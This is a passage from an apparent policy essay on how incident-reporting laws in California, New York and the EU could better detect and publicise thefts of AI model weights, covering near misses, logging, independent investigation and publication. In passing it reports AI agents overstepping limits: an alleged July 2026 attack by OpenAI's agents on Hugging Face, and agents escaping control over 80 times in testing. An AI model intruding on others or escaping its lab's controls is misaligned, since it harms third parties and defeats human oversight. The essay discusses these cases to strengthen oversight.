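The objection is much weaker once the details are known. If the intruder used a previously unknown flaw in commercial software, a good lab might have suffered the same theft. But if he used a key that the lab had left working for two months after being warned about it, as xAI did in 2025, it is hard to call the lab's security reasonable. The entry point and the history of warnings are the most useful details for judging the lab. Dwell time, or how long the intruder went undetected, is less useful because a skilled intruder can hide from a competent security team for a long time.

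Judging reasonableness also requires a comparison with other labs. The EU Code uses the term "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practices are those that providers of these models accept as working best. To show that a lab fell short of best practice, an official would need to know how other labs guard their weights, and one lab's breach report doesn't contain that information.

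### Does anyone have to identify the thief?

If a lab claims to resist only certain attackers, it can respond to any breach by saying the attacker wasn't one of them. For example, a theft by a foreign intelligence service doesn't contradict a goal of stopping ten professionals with a budget of €1 million. Neither the American forms nor the EU's list includes the attacker's identity. The lab might not know who the attacker was, and if it's unsure, it has an incentive to blame a government, because being breached by a government sounds less careless than being breached by an amateur.

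But knowing how an attack was done can sometimes substitute for knowing who did it. Suppose a foreign service got the weights by sending one employee a fake login page and then using an account that should have been closed. Ten professionals could have done the same for far less than €1 million. The claim that the lab's defences would stop such a team is therefore false, even though the actual thief was more powerful than the attackers the lab aimed to stop.

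A theft doesn't always disprove a lab's claim that it can stop weaker attackers. If the thief used an expensive and previously unknown flaw, the theft doesn't show that a weaker team could have succeeded. Nor does it if investigators can't work out how the thief got in, which is likely if the logs have expired. If the thief recruited an employee, the theft instead tests what the lab promised about insiders, and the lab has more freedom to decide how capable an insider it means to stop.

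Anthropic's "most attackers" claim is also hard to test because one successful theft doesn't show how many attempts failed. If a thousand groups had tried and one succeeded, the lab would have been well protected against most of them. To test the claim by counting, a report would have to include the failed attempts, and a lab can only count the attempts it notices. The thief's method is again better evidence, because if most of the thousand groups could have used it, the lab was lucky that only one did.

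## How could incident reports test security better?

California and New York would learn of more thefts if labs had to report stolen weights whether or not anyone had been hurt. But labs can report only the thefts they notice, so the states would also have to require them to monitor access to the weights and keep the records. An independent investigator would then have to examine the worst cases and publish what went wrong. The US government had a board that did this for cyberattacks in general. In 2024 the board showed that Microsoft had given the public a wrong explanation of a major hack, and nine months later a new administration dismissed the board's members.

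Politicians have taken incident reporting more seriously since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But most of their proposals concern AI agents that break into other companies, and some would not cover a person stealing a lab's weights.

### Removing the injury condition

The simplest reform is to delete the words "that results in death or bodily injury" from the clause on model weights in both states' laws. A lab would then have to report any theft it detected, whether the thief was a foreign intelligence service (Case A), an employee (Case B) or someone who posted the weights online (Case C). It still wouldn't have to report an intruder who only read the staff forum (Case E).

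California officials have a slightly different aim. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53 treats loss of control and unauthorized access to weights as separate kinds of incident, each with its own injury condition, so the Legislature could easily remove one condition and leave the other.

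The agencies published their answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. In his announcement, reprinted in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom promises wider incident reporting but doesn't specify which incidents it would add. The agencies also recommend cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A shorter deadline makes no difference to a theft that the lab doesn't have to report. The recommendations aren't binding, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

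In August, OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require labs to monitor models during training and evaluation for signs that they might breach a third party's security and access its confidential data. It also wanted stronger protections to stop models from getting around a lab's internal controls. Engadget called this a reversal because OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024, but the bill OpenAI opposed that year was SB 1047, and SB 53 didn't exist until 2025.

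OpenAI's amendment would help with detection, which failed badly in July. But it addresses the kind of incident OpenAI had just admitted to, in which a model intrudes on a third party. It wouldn't change what OpenAI has to do after a spy copies its weights.

The table compares the proposals. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses.

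| Proposal | Covers an AI agent that hacks another company? | Covers a person who quietly steals weights? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's amendment | Yes, through monitoring | No |
| Newsom's September order | Yes | Not mentioned |
| The agencies' November report | Probably | Unclear |
| GovAI's brief | Yes | Probably, as a near miss |
| Deleting the injury condition for weights | No | Yes |

On 4 September the legislators who wrote the state laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on the labs to negotiate a voluntary safety pact that third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the pact wouldn't replace legislation. Wiener has since won a seat in Congress and promised to introduce AI safety legislation there. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a federal bill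 called FRONTIER that includes incident reporting and would override state law in three areas. If Congress copied the injury condition into such a bill, the states might lose the chance to remove it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, offers some support for removing the condition. It explains SB 53 as a way to avoid both the risk of entrenching bad policies by acting too early and the risk of leaving people exposed to serious harm by waiting. The law lets labs design their own precautions, and in return the state is supposed to get evidence about risks and ways to verify the labs' claims. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* says California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If the law is meant to produce evidence before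 a disaster, it makes little sense to collect evidence of theft only after someone is hurt.

Michael Chen and Tino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the study, are now close to the people who will decide. Chen works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and Cuéllar is Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

The main worry about removing the condition is that it would make the clause too broad. Read literally, the clause would cover an engineer who opened a weight file the day after his permission expired. Legislators could avoid this by requiring a report only when somebody has copied the weights without permission, or when the lab can't rule out that an intruder did. Few companies train models this large, so the state could handle some unnecessary reports. If 15 labs each sent one report a month, an official would read about one every two days.

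### Near misses and the aviation precedent

A near miss in weight security might be an intruder stopped by an alarm just before reaching the weights, or a published key that the lab disabled before anyone used it. The EU's Code of Practice already tells signatories to track near misses. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect theirs routinely.

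Aviation has the best-known incident reporting system. Under the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots and others send accounts of incidents, including their own mistakes, to NASA rather than to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the identifying details and returns that part of the form to the sender without keeping a copy. The FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations that people report within ten days, according to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*. Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations and repeat offenders don't qualify.

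The system makes it safer to report a mistake than to hope nobody finds out, which strengthens the filing step in the chain from intrusion to evidence. GovAI wants governments to pilot similar protection, known as a safe harbour, for labs that report early and candidly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving firms that disclose near misses regulatory "good faith" credits or protection from liability. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal, would combine safe harbours with penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting.

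However, a confidential report can't show the public that a lab's security claim was false. A safe harbour could also protect a careless lab from the penalties it deserves. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that few reporting systems both teach an industry about its mistakes and hold companies accountable, because people who fear fines don't volunteer information. It suggests running separate systems. Labs could report confirmed thefts of weights to a regulator, with full legal consequences, and near misses to an independent body under a safe harbour. Aviation's safe harbour similarly excludes accidents.

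Anonymity would be harder to achieve than in aviation, because America has many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier labs. If a report described a flaw in one lab's unusual hardware, experts would probably guess which lab it was. It might work better to let individual engineers and contractors file reports themselves, as pilots do. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. An engineer would need protection from the lab as well as the regulator, since either might punish him. It would help to extend California's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, as the state's agencies recommend.

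#### Too many reports

Near misses could produce far more filings than thefts. OpenAI alone told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Fifteen labs with similar totals would have filed 1,200 reports, and a serious one could go unread. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that wider reporting would be a burden, especially if officials have to review each report by hand. But they also note the argument that small incidents can together reveal a serious problem.

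European financial regulation offers a partial solution. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms combine related incidents that share a root cause. Under a similar rule for AI labs, if 50 of OpenAI's agents had escaped through the same flaw, officials would read one report on the flaw that included the number of escapes. Labs could report thefts immediately and near misses in quarterly batches. Ziosi and colleagues say that how to triage incident information is one of the choices California has to make early, and this choice seems at least as important as how many events the law covers.

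### Monitoring and logs

A duty to monitor would improve detection. GovAI wants the law to specify the data that developers must preserve. For weights, a sensible minimum would be a record of everyone who opened the files, every machine that held a copy, and how much data left those machines. The lab would need to keep these records for well over a year, since some of the stealthiest intrusions last that long. It would also need to store them where someone with access to the weights can't delete them.

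In the previous section's invented example, a monitoring duty could make a lack of reports stronger evidence of good security. The weak lab suffers an intrusion in 40 percent of years and the strong lab in 5 percent, and each reports 90 percent of the reportable intrusions it detects. Suppose every intrusion is reportable, and the duty raises the share of intrusions that the weak lab detects from 30 to 60 percent but leaves the strong lab's share at 70 percent. The weak lab would then file a report in 21.6 percent of years (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9) and the strong lab in 3.15 percent (0.05 × 0.7 × 0.9). If a lab initially had a 50 percent chance of being weak, five years without a report would lower that chance to about 26 percent, compared with about 40 percent without the duty.

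Automated monitoring has limits. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of them. Those were presumably mostly ordinary service problems, and users notice when a service stops working. Nobody outside the lab notices when someone copies a file, so detecting a theft of weights depends more on automated monitoring. Too many alarms are also a problem, because staff have to check each one and may start to ignore them.

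Without logs, a lab might not be able to tell after a break-in whether the thief took anything. Labs might object that the law would force them to keep a detailed guide to their own defences, which could help a thief, but a thief who can read the logs already has extensive access to the lab. Labs might also object that logging threatens people's privacy. That concern is serious for records of users' chats, but records of access to weights mostly concern a small number of employees doing sensitive work.

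Somebody also has to check that the monitoring works. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that California had no systematic way to verify whether labs follow their own frameworks and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. California's agencies now propose licensed verification organisations that would have enough access to test the labs and would give the state unredacted findings. To test monitoring directly without waiting for a real theft, a verifier could copy a harmless file as large as the weights and measure how long the lab takes to notice.

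Verifiers may go easy on labs that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The agencies suggest the state could assign auditors itself, which would remove much of that pressure.

### Independent investigation and the Microsoft case

A company that investigates its own breach controls which questions get asked and which answers the public hears. The Biden administration created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 as an outside investigator of major cyberattacks. Its members came from government and the private sector. The board published its review of a hack of Microsoft on 2 April 2024.

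In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, at 22 organisations. They forged login credentials with a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to recognise genuine users. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and still accepted it in 2023, because it had stopped replacing such keys after a replacement caused an outage in 2021. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the hackers, using detailed logs available only to customers with a more expensive licence.

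That September, Microsoft announced how it thought the hackers had got the key. It said that a system crash in 2021 had produced a memory snapshot containing the key, that staff had moved the snapshot to a less protected network, and that the hackers had probably found it there through an engineer's compromised account. The board discovered that Microsoft had never found a snapshot containing the key. Microsoft told the board in November that its published account was inaccurate, but it didn't correct it publicly until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly whether it would. It still didn't know how the hackers had got the key, partly because it no longer had the relevant logs.

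The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. It also compared Microsoft with other large cloud providers and found they had controls Microsoft lacked. Outsiders would need that kind of comparison to judge a claim like Google DeepMind's that it uses "state-of-the-art" security, and a single company's breach report can't provide it.

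The review gave the public three of the four facts that make a report useful: who detected the hackers, how long they had been reading mailboxes (at least six weeks for some), and which controls had failed. It couldn't establish how the hackers got in, but it found that Microsoft didn't know either, which customers couldn't have learned from Microsoft's own account at the time.

The board was weak because it couldn't force companies to hand over evidence and an administration could dissolve it at will. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members, along with those of its other advisory committees. The board never finished its investigation of how Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks.

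#### An equivalent for AI labs

GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near misses. METR and Redwood's reports on the Hugging Face attack show how much outsiders can learn, but the two groups needed OpenAI's consent. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Branch (2026) wants Congress to obtain the incident reports and technical findings. He asks in particular what happened between Hugging Face repelling the attack and OpenAI discovering it.

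California's agencies propose that the Office of Emergency Services investigate every time the state orders a lab to shut down a model. This probably wouldn't cover a theft of weights, because the state would have little reason to shut down the lab's copy when the thief could still run his own. To cover thefts, the proposal would have to make theft itself a trigger for an investigation.

Labs may reasonably fear that investigators' findings will be used against them in lawsuits, and that employees will therefore refuse to talk. Aviation has faced the same problem. International rules require investigations of serious near misses in the air, but the aim must be to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, people suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence. A similar rule for AI would still let the public read that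 a lab's claim was false. It would make it harder for the lab's victims to prove their case, though they could still use the underlying evidence if they could get it.

An AI investigator would need powers that the cyber board lacked. Congress could authorize it to demand evidence, and could protect its members from dismissal. Because there are only a handful of labs, the investigator would also struggle to find experts who had never worked for one and didn't hope to. It could exclude anyone with a recent financial interest in the lab under investigation or its rivals.

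### Publishing the findings

California and New York plan to publish only anonymous totals, and the EU plans to publish nothing, so the public won't learn from these publications which lab had which incident. Legislators could instead require a short public summary that names the lab and states the four facts, once publication is safe. GovAI recommends the more limited step of making labs plan how to fix their failures, checking that they do, and sharing the lessons across the industry.

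Publishing a summary too early could help the next attacker, but the four facts carry different risks. A new thief would gain little from learning that an earlier theft went unnoticed for seven weeks or that an outsider raised the alarm, so a lab could publish both facts almost at once, unless police were still watching the earlier thief. The lab should withhold the entry point and the failed control until it has fixed them and warned others with the same weakness. The review of the Microsoft breach came out about nine and a half months after the State Department discovered the intrusion, and it still gave the public a damning account.

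The law should set a deadline for publishing the incident summary, perhaps a year, and only someone other than the lab should be able to extend it. Otherwise a lab could keep finding reasons to wait. Some weaknesses take years to fix, especially in hardware, and then the summary could leave out the technical details but still disclose that a promised control had failed.

Reporting forms also need better questions. Sidhu and colleagues report that a European Commission template includes questions about when an incident began, when it ended and when somebody detected it. The template appears to be for high-risk products rather than general-purpose models, because the other details they mention include serial numbers and firmware versions. Another form could easily adopt the detection question, which would give officials the dwell time directly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries,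 has proposed a common framework of 29 criteria for AI incident reports, which covers causes and deployment in much more detail. Its definition of an incident requires actual harm, so it would have to include near misses to cover a silent theft.

### Hacked regulators and duplicate forms

A government office that holds reports about stolen weights would itself be worth hacking. The hackers in the Microsoft case read American officials' email, and in January 2024 intruders got into two systems at CISA, the agency due to receive reports under the federal rule on critical infrastructure. California's emergency office may be an easier target than Microsoft or CISA.

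The risk that a spy steals a report is a good reason to limit what labs send. In its first report, a lab could say only that somebody has taken the weights, when it found out and whom to call, and inspectors could read the technical details at the lab. A spy who stole that report would still learn that the lab had detected the theft, which is valuable to him if he is the thief. But the state can't warn anyone or help contain the damage without accepting some risk. IAPS recommended giving the government resources to protect and analyse what it receives, and legislators should probably fund this before they widen the reporting duty.

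Employees who are trying to stop an intruder may also have to help fill in the reporting forms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that deadlines differ between regimes, from New York's flat 72 hours to the tiers in California and the EU. If a listed American lab's weights were stolen and caused a death in Europe, the lab might have to file with California, New York, the AI Office and the SEC, and perhaps also with a European cybersecurity authority and CISA. California's proposed 48-hour deadline would add another. Governments could agree on a common first form that the lab sends to all of them, and ask their separate questions later. SB 53 already lets California accept a suitable federal report in place of its own, but that clause would need to require that the federal rule cover thefts that cause no injuries.

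Some duplication is useful if the reports come from different people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2024 for combining mandatory reports, voluntary ones and reports from the public. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for extending independent reporting to openly available models and AI agents. That could also help detect the use of stolen weights, because a cloud company or a victim with no connection to the lab may be the first to notice signs that a thief is using a model.

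Overlapping reports can give a rough estimate of how many incidents everyone missed. Suppose labs report ten intrusions in a year, insiders and outsiders independently report eight, and four appear on both lists. The labs have then reported half of the intrusions that the others found. If they report half of all intrusions, the true total is about 20, of which 14 are known. This estimate is probably too low, because the same conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists, and a silent theft by a spy might appear on neither. In aviation, where many people can see an incident, reporting can be very complete. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the FAA's systems, which supplement one main source with at least ten others, capture 91 percent of commercial aircraft collisions with wildlife.
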